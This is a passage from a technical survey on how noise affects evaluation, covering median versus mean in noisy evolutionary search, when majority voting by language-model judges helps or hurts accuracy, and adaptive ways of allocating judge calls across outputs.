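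Taking the median fails in the final segment, where four readings in five are just below $-n^4$ regardless of the string. Every string there therefore has the same median, which is lower than any reading elsewhere. With 1.2 million measurements per string, a search on 1,000 digits would get down to six 0s and then reject every better string, including the perfect one.

Another percentile wouldn't solve the problem either. The search would have to use a percentile above the 80th to pick out the informative readings in the final segment, but in the coin-flip segment that percentile returns $3{,}000 + k$, which favours strings with more 0s.

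Morinaga and Akimoto propose a related method called sign averaging, which compares readings in pairs and takes a majority vote on which string is better. This resembles asking a judge several times which of two answers is better. On segmented noise, sign averaging gets stuck at the same place as the median. Any string in the final segment beats a string in the spike segment in only 20% of pairs, so a majority vote over many pairs nearly always rejects the final-segment string.

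The median can also fail where the mean succeeds. Bian and colleagues' example, called partial noise, affects strings in which fewer than half the digits are 0s. For a string of $n$ digits with $k$ 0s, it returns $k/2$ with probability two thirds and $2(n-k)$ with probability one third. On 100 digits, a string with ten 0s gets a value of 5 or 180, and one with twenty gets 10 or 160. The means, 63.3 and 60, are in the right order, but the medians, 5 and 10, are reversed. A search that uses the mean of $n^3$ measurements takes polynomial time, while one that uses the median takes exponential time at any sample size. The choice between the mean and the median therefore depends on which one preserves the true order.

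A similar reversal could happen in grading without any enormous scores, though this too is inferred from artificial problems. Suppose a script records a score of 1 whenever it fails to read a judge's reply. The better of two answers scores 8, but the script fails on 20% of its judgements. The worse answer always scores 7. Comparing one judgement of each answer picks the better one 80% of the time. But the better answer's average tends towards 6.6, so comparing averages picks it only 23% of the time with 25 judgements of each answer, and 8% with 100. Comparing medians of 25 judgements picks it more than 99.9% of the time. If the script failed on 80% of the replies, the median would be wrong too, and the evaluator would have to know what the 1s meant and remove them.

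### Larger populations and scores that the search keeps

Later results on more ordinary noise weaken the case for resampling as the standard remedy. Antipov and colleagues studied OneMax under noise that flips each digit independently before a measurement, and proved that an offspring population tolerates this noise even when it disturbs a constant fraction of all measurements. The search needs only a constant multiple of $\ln n$ new strings per round and measures each once. Its total number of measurements is then on the order of $n\log n$, the same as without noise. The closest earlier result, for one-bit noise, required more than $n$ strings per round and guaranteed a running time no better than order $n^3\log n$.

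Their proof rests on how much of the apparent progress is real. Suppose the search flips each digit with probability χ/*n* when it makes a new string, and the noise then flips each digit with probability *q*/*n*. Where the measured version of the new string differs from its parent, the search made the change itself with probability of about

$$\frac{\chi}{\chi+q}$$

If the two rates are equal, about half of the apparent progress is real. With a population, at least one new string usually looks as good as its parent, so the search rarely has to move backwards.

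*Runtime Analysis of the $(\mu + 1)$-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for parent populations in simulations with normally distributed noise. At the highest noise level, small populations progressed several orders of magnitude more slowly than without noise. Larger populations avoided most of this slowdown, and the best population size increased with the noise.

Antipov and Doerr found that a search can also become more robust by taking fewer measurements. They compared the standard (1+1) algorithm with a version that keeps its scores, running each 128 times per setting on LeadingOnes, with strings of 8 to 512 digits and a limit of $100n^2$ rounds. In one setting, noise disturbed only about one measurement in 512 on the longest strings. At that length, the version that kept its scores found the perfect string in every run, while the standard version never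 found it and its best string reached 59% of the maximum score on average.

In the noisiest setting, about 63% of measurements were disturbed, which is more than the proof covers. The standard search's best 512-digit string averaged less than 10% of the maximum score. Across all lengths, the version that kept its scores found the perfect string within the limit in every run but one, and that run succeeded after about 1.4 times the limit.

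The standard search does worst near the optimum, where most proposals are harmful and a single reading that scores the current string too low is enough to make the search accept one. A search that keeps an inflated score usually recovers, because a string whose true score is that high tends to be only a few changes away.

That recovery is possible only if some string's true score is as high as the inflated one. Under symmetric noise on ten digits, a string with three 0s can score 13, while the perfect string always scores 10. A search that kept the 13 would reject the perfect string from then on. It would accept only strings with at least three 0s, and each new high score would raise the score needed for acceptance, until the search settled on the string of all 0s with a score of 20.

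## Majority votes on easy and hard outputs

The theory of noisy search also applies to grading, with outputs in place of candidate strings and judgements in place of noisy measurements. In both settings, whether repetition helps depends on the sign of the expected comparison. If a correct yes-or-no judgement scores +1 and an incorrect one scores −1, a judge who is right about an output with probability *p* has an expected score of 2*p* − 1. This score is negative when *p* is below one half, which makes the output the counterpart of a reversed comparison.

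The exponential running times and thresholds such as $n^5$ do not apply to grading, because an evaluator usually makes one decision about each output. The rise and fall also has a different cause. On LeadingOnes, the search needed accurate comparisons during the climb and one lucky comparison at the top. In grading, extra votes on a single output either keep increasing accuracy or keep reducing it, unless *p* is exactly one half, 0 or 1. Accuracy can rise and then fall only across a set of outputs, when it increases for some and decreases for others at different rates.

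### When accuracy rises and then falls

Suppose half the outputs in a dataset are easy, so a judge grades each of them correctly 85% of the time. The other half are hard, and the judge is right about each of them only 40% of the time. If repeated judgements of the same output are independent, a majority vote has these accuracies:

| Judgements (*m*) | Easy outputs | Hard outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
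| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Three judgements raise overall accuracy by about two points, but eleven leave it slightly below the accuracy of a single judgement.

To see why, add two votes to an odd number *m*. They can change the result only if the first *m* votes split as evenly as possible and both new votes go against the majority. Writing *M* for (*m* + 1)/2, the change in accuracy on an output is

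$$\binom{m}{M}\,[p(1-p)]^{M}\,(2p-1)$$

The last factor gives the direction of the change. The middle factor determines how quickly the changes shrink as votes are added, and they shrink most slowly when *p* is close to one half. In the example, going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 8.9 points on the easy outputs and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five adds 3.4 and removes 3.5, and going from five to seven adds 1.5 and removes 2.8. With seven votes, the majority is right on nearly all the easy outputs, but accuracy on the hard ones can still fall much further.

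Now let a share α of the outputs be easy, with accuracy $p_1$ above one half, and let the rest be hard, with accuracy $p_2$ below it. Overall accuracy rises and then falls exactly when

$$\alpha\,(2p_1-1)\,p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)\,p_2(1-p_2) \quad\text{and}\quad p_1+p_2>1$$

provided that $p_1$ is below 1. The longer inequality ensures that the step from one vote to three helps. The shorter one says that the judge is closer to a coin flip on the hard outputs than on the easy ones, so the losses outlast the gains.

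If the judge is right 85% of the time on easy outputs and 40% on hard ones, voting raises accuracy at first only if more than 35% of the outputs are easy. If fewer are, accuracy falls from the start. If 90% are easy, accuracy rises from 80.5% with one judgement to 92.2% with eleven and then falls towards 90%, so a very large vote is worse than a moderate one but still much better than a single judgement. Accuracy can also fall before it rises. If the judge is right 65% of the time on half the outputs and 10% on the other half, accuracy dips slightly at three votes and then increases.

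Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that when a fair coin breaks ties, a majority vote with an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as one with one fewer vote. A fourth yes-or-no judgement therefore adds no accuracy to the first three unless a fifth follows.

### Evidence from models that answer questions

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) provided the first systematic evidence of this pattern in language models, though it studied models answering questions, not grading answers. The first system it tested, Vote, asks a model the same question many times and returns the most common answer. The second, Filter-Vote, also has the model check each of its answers, and counts only those it labels correct, or all of them if it labels none correct.

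They ran both systems with GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions: 151 on high-school physics, 817 that test for common misconceptions, 198 written by scientists, and 500 claims to fact-check. On the fact-checking claims, the accuracy of both systems rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. On the physics questions, Vote's accuracy rose and then fell, while Filter-Vote's fell and then rose.

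Chen and colleagues called a question easy if Vote would give the right answer with an unlimited number of calls, and difficult if it would give a wrong one. They classed 53% of the physics questions as easy and 47% as difficult. More calls increased accuracy on the easy questions and reduced it on the difficult ones. On one easy fact-checking claim, the model chose the right answer 67% of the time. On a difficult one, it chose the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time.

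Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for the best number of calls. In 15 simulated mixtures of easy and hard questions, it matched the best number they observed every time, from 1 call to 30. But the simulated questions had exactly the two levels of difficulty that the formula assumes, so this was an easy test. (The theorem behind the formula has the condition on α the wrong way round in print, but the simulations agree with the version above.)

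For real questions, they fitted a more flexible curve. On the fact-checking claims, they fitted it to the accuracy at six different numbers of calls. Its predictions for 100 randomly chosen numbers of calls correlated highly with the actual accuracy. This suggests that an evaluator could use a pilot to find a good sample size, if the pilot questions have known answers.

Questions with more than two options also have a different threshold for "hard". Suppose a judge can answer "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and is right 40% of the time. With enough votes, the most common verdict will almost certainly be wrong if all the judge's errors are the same verdict, but right if they split evenly, 30% each. With three votes and random tie-breaking, Liu's formulas give accuracies of 35.2% and 42.4% respectively.

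Majority voting over a model's answers has almost no effect on accuracy in some tests. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), four models labelled legal documents, and a vote over three identical calls changed their accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points.

### Evidence from model judges

The clearest case in grading comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A rubric here is a single requirement, such as "the assistant does not quote its hidden instructions". The judge reads a research report or the full record of an AI agent's coding session and decides whether the report or session meets the requirement. Human annotators supplied the gold labels.

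The researchers ran six judges nine times each on a fifth of the benchmark. On coding sessions, majority votes changed the judges' scores by these amounts, in points relative to a single judgement:

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
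| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

As in the worked example, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose and then fell as votes were added. The other five judges scored higher with nine votes than with one, although two dropped slightly after seven. On research reports, all six scored higher with nine votes than with one, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes, since most of the gains came by then.

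They attribute the fall to rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B usually gets wrong. On 19.8% of the coding rubrics, it was right in fewer than half of its nine runs. On these rubrics, single judgements were correct 10.5% of the time, majorities of three 6.5%, and majorities of nine 0%. The last figure had to be zero because the researchers used the same nine runs to identify these rubrics and to take the nine-way vote. A stricter test would identify the hard rubrics with one set of runs and measure the votes' accuracy with another.

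The size of the fall is also uncertain. The coding test had only about 170 rubrics, and its score gives extra weight to small categories and to whichever label is rarer. When accuracy on a fifth of the rubrics falls from 10.5% to zero, overall unweighted accuracy falls by only 2.1 points, so the weighting must account for some of the 3.6-point drop.

Liu notes an earlier case in which Khan and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell slightly as they added votes from a GPT-4 Turbo judge. The judge had to choose between two answers after hearing an AI argue for one of them.

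Other tests of judges found only gains from voting. In *RRC* (2026), a small model compared answers to produce rewards for training another model, and the small model's accuracy kept rising with more votes, though by less each time. *MR. Judge* (2025) reports a clear improvement from voting when a model judges answers about images. These results are compatible with the easy-and-hard model, which predicts steady gains if there are few outputs that the judge usually gets wrong, or if the tests used too few votes to reach the peak.

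Some designers try to remove bad judgements before counting the votes. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers at DeepSeek added up as many as 32 sampled scores for each answer. Because some samples might be biased or poor, they trained a second model to guide the vote. This method resembles Filter-Vote. It can correct the majority vote on a hard output only if the second model is more likely to reject a wrong judgement than a right one.

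The gain from voting also depends on how random the judge's answers are. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu had small models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether two questions were duplicates. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0, its single-call accuracy fell, but the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest single-call accuracy but gained at most 0.17 points from voting, because it nearly always repeated its answers, including the wrong ones.

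The ranking of two judges can therefore depend on the number of votes. On another task, with a single call, Phi-4-mini at a high temperature was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at a low temperature, but with five calls it was 1.04 points more accurate. An evaluator who plans to take five votes should compare judges using five votes each.

### Searches guided by a model judge

A search that uses a model judge to measure fitness is closer to the original theory because it compares candidates repeatedly. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) describes such a search for tasks with no objective score. Its designers recognised that a judge's errors include bias as well as random variation, and they had the judge assess several narrow sub-tasks instead of giving one overall verdict. This may reduce the bias, which repeating the overall verdict would not do.

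*Feedback Over Form* (2026) shows the effect of too few measurements, although it measured fitness with programming problems rather than a judge. The search evolved ways of combining small coding models and tested each candidate once per generation on 25 problems, so solving one problem by luck raised a candidate's score by four percentage points. Retesting the main configurations and averaging five runs gave scores 5–7% lower. The best candidate after retesting did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

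The researchers recommend averaging three to five runs per candidate in future searches. Candidates that scored well by luck would then be less likely to survive. With a model judge, the search would also more consistently favour whatever the judge overrates, such as length. It is an open question whether this produces the full rise and fall that Qian and colleagues proved for LeadingOnes. An experiment could settle this by varying only the number of judgements per candidate and having people grade the final results.

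### Why an average can hide outputs that get worse

In the worked example, going from one judgement to three raises overall accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers accuracy on the hard half of the outputs by 4.8 points. An evaluator who looks only at overall accuracy would conclude that voting helps and miss the drop on hard outputs. The drop matters most when people act on individual grades, for instance when a judge decides which answers to block or which essays pass.

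The average for a single judgement doesn't show what voting will do, either. Liu constructed five datasets on which a single judgement is right exactly 75% of the time:

| How often the judge is right | 1 vote | 5 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on 75% of outputs, never on the rest | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Always on two thirds, 25% of the time on the rest | 75% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| 90% of the time on 70%, 40% of the time on the rest | 75% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
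| Always on 58%, 60% of the time on 21%, 20% of the time on 21% | 75% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Always on 49%, 51% of the time on the rest | 75% | 75.4% | 100% |

The last column is the share of outputs on which the judge is right more than half the time. It can differ greatly from the accuracy of a majority vote over any practical number of judgements. In the last row, five votes raise accuracy by less than half a point, although an unlimited number would raise it by 25 points.

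Repeated judgements alone do not reveal which outputs are hard. A judge that votes 60 to 40 for a verdict may be right 60% of the time on that output, or only 40% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires a gold label. In Yagubyan's experiment, for example, the two judges' majority verdicts after 50 trials agreed on only 76% of the pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, at least one judge had settled on the wrong verdict for each of the other 24%, and more votes from that judge would have made the error more certain.

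Liu shows that a small pilot with gold labels and two judgements per output is enough to bound the accuracy of a larger majority vote. A majority vote of three is certain to be more accurate than a single judgement if outputs with exactly one correct judgement are more than twice as common as outputs with two wrong ones. In the worked example, the figures are 36.8% and 19.1%, so the condition is narrowly missed. These figures imply that a majority vote of three would be right between 62.1% and 70.1% of the time, and the true value is 64.6%.

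The test refers to true rates, so an evaluator with a small pilot must allow for sampling error. If the two judgements rarely disagree, the evaluator can rule out a worthwhile gain from three votes, because replacing a single judgement with a majority of three changes accuracy by at most half the rate of disagreement. In one of Liu's settings, Qwen's repeated judgements differed on about 0.6% of examples, so three votes could have changed its accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

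A pilot with five labelled judgements per output lets an evaluator estimate the accuracy of majority votes of up to five judgements. Predicting the accuracy of much larger votes requires further assumptions, because Liu proves that datasets with identical results for votes of up to five can differ for larger ones. Adding more outputs to the pilot makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the need for these assumptions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a vote of 15 is better than a vote of five generally needs 15 judgements for at least some labelled outputs, and should check how many of those outputs got worse as well as whether average accuracy rose.

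## Giving more judgements to the outputs whose scores vary most

Fixed sampling gives every output the same number of judgements, although judges score some outputs much more consistently than others. In an example from Saha and colleagues, a judge's scores for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" might have a variance of 0.0001, while its scores for an answer about effective leadership might have a variance of 10. One call to the judge is enough for the arithmetic answer, but the leadership answer needs many.

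Suppose an evaluator can make at most *B* calls to a judge to score *K* outputs. The scores for output *i* have variance $\sigma_i^2$, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. After $n_i$ calls, the output's average score has a standard error of $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n_i}$. The evaluator wants to make the largest of the *K* standard errors as small as possible, so that no output is badly scored.

### Shares proportional to variance

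The problem is easy if the evaluator knows the variances. As long as some outputs have larger standard errors than others, moving calls to them from the more precisely scored outputs reduces the largest error. The moves stop helping when all the standard errors are equal, which happens when each output's share of the calls is proportional to its variance:

$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{standard error of every output} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{B}}$$

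Suppose an evaluator has 120 calls for ten outputs. Two outputs are noisy, each with a score variance of 4, and eight are steady, each with a variance of 0.5. The table compares three ways of dividing the calls.

| Shares | Calls per noisy output | Calls per steady output | Standard error, noisy | Standard error, steady | Standard error of the ten-output average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
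| Proportional to standard deviation | 24 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.088 |
| Proportional to variance | 40 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.100 |

To get the noisy outputs' standard error down to 0.32 with equal shares, the evaluator would need 40 calls for every output, or 400 in total. That is 3.3 times as many as adaptive sampling needs. This factor is always the largest variance divided by the average variance (here 4 divided by 1.2). If all outputs are equally noisy, the factor is 1 and adaptive sampling saves no calls. The factor approaches *K* when a single output has nearly all the variance.

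The better-known rule makes each output's share of the calls proportional to its standard deviation. Jerzy Neyman derived it in 1934 for surveys that sample several groups of people and combine the results, and statisticians call it Neyman allocation. It minimises the sum of the squared standard errors, and therefore the error of the overall average. One more call on an output lowers that sum by $\sigma_i^2/(n_i(n_i+1))$. In the bottom row of the table, a 41st call on a noisy output would lower it by 0.002, and a sixth call on a steady output by 0.017. To reduce the sum, an evaluator should therefore move calls back to the steady outputs. If some outputs count for more in the average, the right share is proportional to weight times standard deviation, as *Approximate Function Evaluation via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) notes.

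Equal shares and variance-proportional shares give the same sum of squared errors, $K\sum_j\sigma_j^2/B$, whatever the variances are. So an evaluator who only wants a system's average score gains nothing by switching from equal to variance-proportional shares. Variance-proportional shares help when each output's score matters, for instance when the scores are used to select responses for a training set. Neyman allocation is again the right rule for choosing between two answers, because the error of the difference depends on the sum of the two squared standard errors.

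### How ROBIN and ROBIN-HOOD choose the next call

Saha and colleagues turn the variance-proportional rule into two algorithms. ROBIN assumes the variances are known. At each step it calls the judge on the output with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, its current squared standard error. Repeating this step produces the shares in the formula above, to within rounding.

They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, ROBIN's largest error is at most

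$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{B}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

(The theorem omits the 2, but its proof includes it.) For the ten outputs above and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.1 points, or about three and a half standard errors. It is that wide because it covers all ten outputs at once.

ROBIN-HOOD is the version for unknown variances:

1. Call the judge $t_0$ times on every output, and calculate the variance of each output's scores, $\hat\sigma_i^2$. This is the pilot.
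2. Replace each estimate with an upper bound, $V_i = \hat\sigma_i^2 \big/ \left(1-\sqrt{4\ln(4KB/\delta)/n_i}\right)$.
3. Call the judge on the output with the largest $V_i/n_i$.
4. Update that output's average, variance and upper bound, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The method uses an upper bound because a few scores can agree by chance and make a noisy output look steady. If the pilot is long enough, $V_i$ lies between the true variance and three times the true variance, with high probability. Every output then gets at least a third of its ideal share of judgements, so the largest standard error is at most about 1.7 times the ideal.

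But the theorem requires a very long pilot, with $16\ln(4KB/\delta)$ calls per output. For 1,000 outputs, a budget of 50,000 calls and δ = 0.007, that is 385 calls each, so the pilot alone would take nearly eight times the whole budget. In their experiments, Saha and colleagues used $4\ln(1/\delta)$ instead, or about 20 calls per output, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments. With 20 calls, the formula in step 2 gives a negative number, so they presumably used a smaller logarithm there as well.

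Similar rules existed before model judges. *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues, 2015) considers an online poll that must estimate customers' opinion of every product equally well. Its algorithms sample each product twice, then keep sampling wherever an upper bound on the variance, divided by the number of samples so far, is largest. *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012) describes MC-UCB, the counterpart for Neyman's goal, which uses an upper bound on the standard deviation instead of the variance.

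### Tests on HelpSteer2

Saha and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 prompts and responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset that also has human ratings. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response 30 times from 0 to 4 on each of four qualities. The researchers then simulated further calls by drawing at random from the 30 stored scores. (The abstract also names Summarize-From-Feedback, a dataset of summaries, but the paper gives results only for HelpSteer2.)

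The table shows the largest error among the 1,000 outputs when GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, averaged over 50 runs.

| Quality | Equal, 50,000 calls | ROBIN-HOOD, 50,000 | ROBIN, 50,000 | Equal, 100,000 calls | ROBIN-HOOD, 100,000 | ROBIN, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.381 | 0.320 | 0.287 | 0.251 |
| Correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.273 | 0.321 | 0.249 | 0.187 |
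| Helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.263 | 0.291 | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| Verbosity | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.289 | 0.225 |

Across both judges, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error with 50,000 calls was 16% to 36% lower than that of equal shares. The researchers conclude that it needs about half as many calls for the same accuracy, which somewhat overstates the saving. With 50,000 calls, it matched or beat equal shares with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, but its error was 6% to 22% higher in the other four.

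The gap between ROBIN-HOOD's error and ROBIN's also widened as the budget grew. ROBIN-HOOD's error was at most 10% higher with 50,000 calls, but 12% to 33% higher with 100,000. When the researchers shortened the pilot to about 11 calls per output, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 calls, dividing the calls equally among outputs gave an error nearly as low.

These budgets of 50 or 100 judgements per output are much larger than most evaluators use, and the pilot alone takes 20. At the prices Saha and colleagues quote, the pilot for 1,000 outputs costs about $200 with a model and $100,000 with people. Someone who had planned on three or five judgements per output can't run the pilot.

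### What a small pilot misses

A pilot wastes no calls as long as it gives each output no more than the steadiest outputs would have received anyway. In the ten-output example, a pilot of five calls each leaves 70 calls, exactly enough to bring the two noisy outputs to 40 each. A pilot of ten calls each leaves only 20, so the noisy outputs end up with 20 each and a standard error of 0.45, which achieves only about half of the possible improvement.

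A short pilot can also miss an answer's rare scores. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 4 nine times in ten and a 0 otherwise, so the scores have a variance of 1.44. The pilot scores will all be 4s 59% of the time in a pilot of five, and 12% of the time in a pilot of twenty. When they are all 4s, the estimated variance is zero. ROBIN-HOOD's upper bound is a multiple of the estimate, so it is zero too, and the algorithm never calls the judge on that answer again. The answer keeps an average of 4, although the judge's long-run average is 3.6. This probably explains why the errors on HelpSteer2 levelled off, and why the shorter pilot made things worse.

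Economists face the same problem when they use a pilot study to decide how to divide people between a treatment and a control group. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) reports simulated pilots of 30 people, based on four real field experiments. Neyman allocation with estimated variances had an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine settings, because if everyone in one group of the pilot had the same result, that group got nobody in the main experiment. The possible gain was small by comparison, since with two groups, even knowing the variances exactly can at most halve the variance of the result compared with an equal split.

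Less extreme mistakes also add up. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculated when an even split is better than one based on a pilot. With normally distributed results and a pilot of ten per group, the even split is better unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. With 25 per group, the threshold falls to 1.23, and it is higher if the results have heavy tails. The calculation should carry over to an evaluator who scores two answers ten times each before dividing the remaining calls, so equal shares are the better choice unless the judge is clearly noisier on one answer.

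As a compromise, Yamin proposes calculating a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applying Neyman's formula to the midpoints. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and the groups' shares stay close to equal. The shares move towards Neyman's as more data comes in. Yamin suggests using roughly $n^{2/3}$ of *n* observations for the pilot, or about 100 out of 1,000.

### Several judges at different prices

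An evaluator may also have a choice of judges. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, generalise the problem to judges with known prices and unknown variances, which can differ from output to output. If judge *j* costs $c_j$ per call, spending an amount *b* on one output buys $b/c_j$ calls and gives a squared standard error of

$$\frac{c_j\,\sigma_{ij}^2}{b}$$

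The best judge for an output is therefore the one with the lowest product of price and variance. If all the judges are right on average, mixing them never improves on using that one alone.

Suppose one judge costs 1 cent per call and another costs 5 cents. On an easy answer, their variances are 2 and 0.5. Cost times variance is 2 for the cheap judge and 2.5 for the expensive one, so the cheap judge gives a more precise score for the same money. Fifty cents gives a standard error of 0.20 with the cheap judge and 0.22 with the expensive one. On a harder answer, the cheap judge's variance rises to 4 while the other's stays at 0.5, so fifty cents gives a standard error of 0.28 with the cheap judge and 0.22 with the expensive one.

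The remaining question is how to divide the money among outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the best share for each output is proportional to

$$\left(c\,\sigma^2\right)^{p/(p+2)}$$

where *c* and $\sigma^2$ belong to the judge chosen for that output, and *p* sets how heavily large errors count. At *p* = 2 the evaluator minimises the sum of squared errors, the exponent is one half, and with equal prices the formula becomes Neyman allocation. As *p* goes to infinity only the largest error counts, the exponent approaches 1, and the shares become proportional to variance. The two rules are points on one scale.

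The algorithm for unknown variances, EST-IVWE, first collects pilot scores from every judge on every output. It adds a fixed margin to each estimated standard deviation before choosing judges and dividing the remaining calls among the outputs, so an output whose pilot scores all agree still gets more calls. The final averages use only scores collected after the pilot, because a chance run of similar pilot scores would otherwise affect both an output's average and the number of calls it gets.

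However, the margin is very conservative. With 1,000 outputs, three judges, 20 pilot calls for each output-judge pair and δ = 0.05, it is 4.6 points on a 0-to-4 scale, where no standard deviation can exceed 2. The noisiest possible output would then receive only about twice as much of the budget as one whose scores never vary, if their calls cost the same. In simulations with 1,000 outputs and ten judges, EST-IVWE beat equal shares and came close to the ideal allocation, but even the smallest budget paid for roughly 10,000 calls per output. A variant that assumes normally distributed scores and drops the margin did as well or better.

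Lee and colleagues' algorithm also beat equal shares on HelpSteer2 with three model judges, but all three had the same price. They tested different prices only on synthetic data. The hardest case was also the most realistic, with noisier judges costing less. Price multiplied by variance was then similar across judges, so the algorithm needed a longer pilot to find the best one.

### Calls near a threshold

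Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, consider questions such as how many outputs a judge would give the top score of 5 more than 75% of the time. Answering such questions doesn't require an accurate score for every output. For each output, their method keeps a probability distribution over the judge's true rate of 5s and updates it after every call. If γ is the probability that this rate is below 75%, the output contributes $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the variance of the count. The method then chooses the output for which another call should reduce that variance most.

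If every rate of 5s is equally likely at the start, an output with three 5s in its first four calls has a 37% chance of having a rate above the 75% threshold. An output with no 5s in four calls has a 0.1% chance, so further calls on it would be wasted. If a judge gives an answer a 5 half the time and a 1 otherwise, the scores have the largest variance possible on a five-point scale, and ROBIN would keep using calls on that answer. But after ten 5s in 20 calls, the chance that the rate exceeds 75% is below 1%, so the Bayesian method would use further calls on other outputs.

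Kher and colleagues tested adaptive allocation on 100 HelpSteer2 responses with two model judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They simulated the calls using the probability of each score from the models' internal outputs, so they knew the true counts, which were 10 for Qwen and 19 for Gemma. Adaptive allocation matched the final accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% fewer calls. At 20 calls per output, its 90% intervals contained the true count in 98% to 100% of runs, compared with 78% for equal allocation on Qwen.

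Those results come from a model that allows any pattern of scores. The researchers also tried an ordinal-probit model, which assumes that each score comes from a single bell curve divided into five bands. Gemma gave some responses mostly scores at the two ends of the scale, and a single bell curve fits that pattern badly. As a result, the ordinal-probit model's 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13% to 23% of runs. Adaptive sampling made this worse because it concentrated the calls on those responses, so the intervals narrowed around a wrong value sooner. Equal allocation is less efficient, but it doesn't concentrate calls on the responses that the model fits badly.

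The saving also depends on how much the outputs differ. In a related experiment, Kher and colleagues repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to a chatbot and counted how many it refused more than 95% of the time. Adaptive allocation saved nothing, because the chatbot refused nearly all the requests almost every time and each one needed many repeats to clear the 95% threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, adaptive allocation saved 54% to 84%.

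### Outputs on which the judge is steadily wrong

All of these methods estimate the judge's long-run average score. Lee and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both assume that this average equals the true score. In their HelpSteer2 simulations, Saha and colleagues used the mean of the judge's 30 stored scores as the "true" score of a response. They report that ROBIN-HOOD's averages correlated better with human ratings as the budget grew, but they don't give the same figures for splitting the budget equally, so the improvement may come from the extra calls alone.

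If the judge is biased, better allocation reduces total error much less. Suppose the judge in the ten-output example scores everything one point too high. Allocating judgements in proportion to variance still cuts the noisy outputs' standard error from 0.58 to 0.32, but their typical total error, including bias, falls only from 1.15 to 1.05.

A low variance also doesn't show whether a judge is reliably right or reliably wrong. A yes-or-no judgement that is correct with probability *p* has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 whether *p* is 90% or 10%. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's single judgements were correct only 10.5% of the time on the coding rubrics it usually got wrong. The average variance on those rubrics was therefore at most 0.094, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. If an evaluator allocated calls in proportion to variance, those rubrics would get fewer than two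 fifths as many as rubrics on which the judge was guessing. More calls wouldn't correct the verdicts, but an evaluator who treats a small standard error as a sign of quality would trust those verdicts most.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero is misleading in a similar way. Lee and colleagues point out that when a judge returns nearly identical scores every time, a pilot has almost no variation to measure. Every output then looks steady, whether or not the judge can assess it accurately.

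With several judges, the assumption affects the choice of judge as well as the number of calls. In Lee and colleagues' test on HelpSteer2, the errors levelled off above zero however much they spent. They suggest this may be because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores used as the truth. They had limited the test to responses for which all three judges had the same most common score, so the judges probably disagree more in ordinary use.

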